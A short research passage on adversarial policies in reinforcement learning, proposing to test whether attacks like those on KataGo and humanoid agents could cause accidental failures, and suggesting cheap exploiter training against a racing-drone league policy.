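The chance that a policy fails without a deliberate attacker depends on how precisely its opponent must act to trigger the failure. A Go player would not make the long series of exact moves needed to capture a ring of stones by chance, but a car can easily drift into the wrong lane at a bad moment. Researchers could estimate the chance of an accidental failure by randomly disturbing the exploiter's actions. If the victim still fails, ordinary behaviour might cause the same failure. If a small disturbance prevents the failure, the main concern is a deliberate attacker.

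For racing drones, the test would take little compute compared with the original training. The humanoid attackers needed less than 3% as much training as their victims, and the attacker that captured KataGo's rings needed about 14%. Even at 14%, training an exploiter against the league policy of Geles and colleagues would take less than four hours on the same graphics card. One exploiter could maximize its own race result, as an ambitious pilot would. A second could earn a reward for collisions that the league drone could have avoided, which would show how the drone behaves when a rival is dangerous but not suicidal.
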